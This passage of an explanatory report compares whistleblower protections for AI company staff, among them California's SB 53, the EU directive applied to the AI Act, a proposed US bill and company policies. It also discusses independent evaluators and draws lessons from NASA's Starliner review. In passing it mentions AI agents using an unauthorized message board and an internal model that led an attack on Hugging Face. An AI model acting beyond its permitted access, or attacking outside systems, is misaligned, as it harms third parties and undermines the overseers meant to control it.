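The right-to-warn letter complained that whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this problem. It protects covered employees who report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects reports that the developer has violated the act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

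| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger; violations of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Other staff, contractors, the press |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Dangers that breach no rule; staff outside Europe |
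| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to substantial dangers | Regulators, Congress, managers | Still a bill |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI staff | Misconduct and serious safety risks, legal or not | Internal channels and outside bodies | OpenAI applies it |

SB 53 sets a high bar for warnings about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The OpenAI team that saw agents on an unauthorized message board in May 2026 would have struggled to claim reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale. It might have had a better case that the company was not following its published framework, if the framework covered such behavior. The on-call responders of 27 June would probably count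 as covered employees, since handling incidents was their job. A product engineer who saw the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who files a report a monthly update on it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. This part is the most likely to change what happens to an ordinary warning, if companies follow it. Monthly updates make it harder for a report to be neglected, as David Lochridge's was between two agencies, and quarterly briefings give directors information that does not depend on the chief executive.

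From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers far more people than California's law but fewer kinds of danger, and it requires employers to show that a dismissal was not retaliation. Much of the AI Act does not apply to internal prototypes such as the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer in San Francisco could report to Brussels, but she would have trouble enforcing European protections against an American employer.

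The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors, protect reports of a substantial danger even if nobody had broken a law, and stop companies from using employment contracts to remove those rights.

Company policies cover more than the laws do but are easier to change. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the company's safety rules, and said the company would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had abandoned its own non-disparagement agreements for departing staff five months earlier. Anthropic has since replaced the 2024 policy, so even a sincere promise in it is worth less than a statute.

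There is little public evidence of anyone using the official channels. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to examine whether OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators, but that complaint was not about a model. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 e-mailed executives, and their warning became public through the New York Times. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized summaries of employees' reports every year from January 2027, which should give the first official indication of whether employees are using the law.

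### Outsiders inside the company

Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who do not depend on a developer for access or money and can publish what they find, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after accidents. AI companies have moved toward a weaker arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could see problems before an accident. By contrast, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in after the July attack, and their examination of it covered one week.

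NASA's safety panel is a useful precedent because its members closely observed the Starliner decision. Before the flight, they asked whether everyone understood who was responsible for risk, and NASA's leaders assured them that everyone did. They also attended the readiness reviews and asked hard questions. Yet they described the process as a model of safety culture, while some of the people involved remembered it for shouting and lobbying.

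The investigators learned about that by interviewing engineers as well as managers. Evaluators at an AI company would need the same access, including private conversations with the on-call staff who see the alerts and the right to read what those staff wrote at the time. Evaluators who see only the final review before a launch would see only the version of each warning that reached senior managers. The panel could only advise. It had noticed the waiver for the crew module's thrusters, but nothing required NASA to explain the waiver before the capsule came down.
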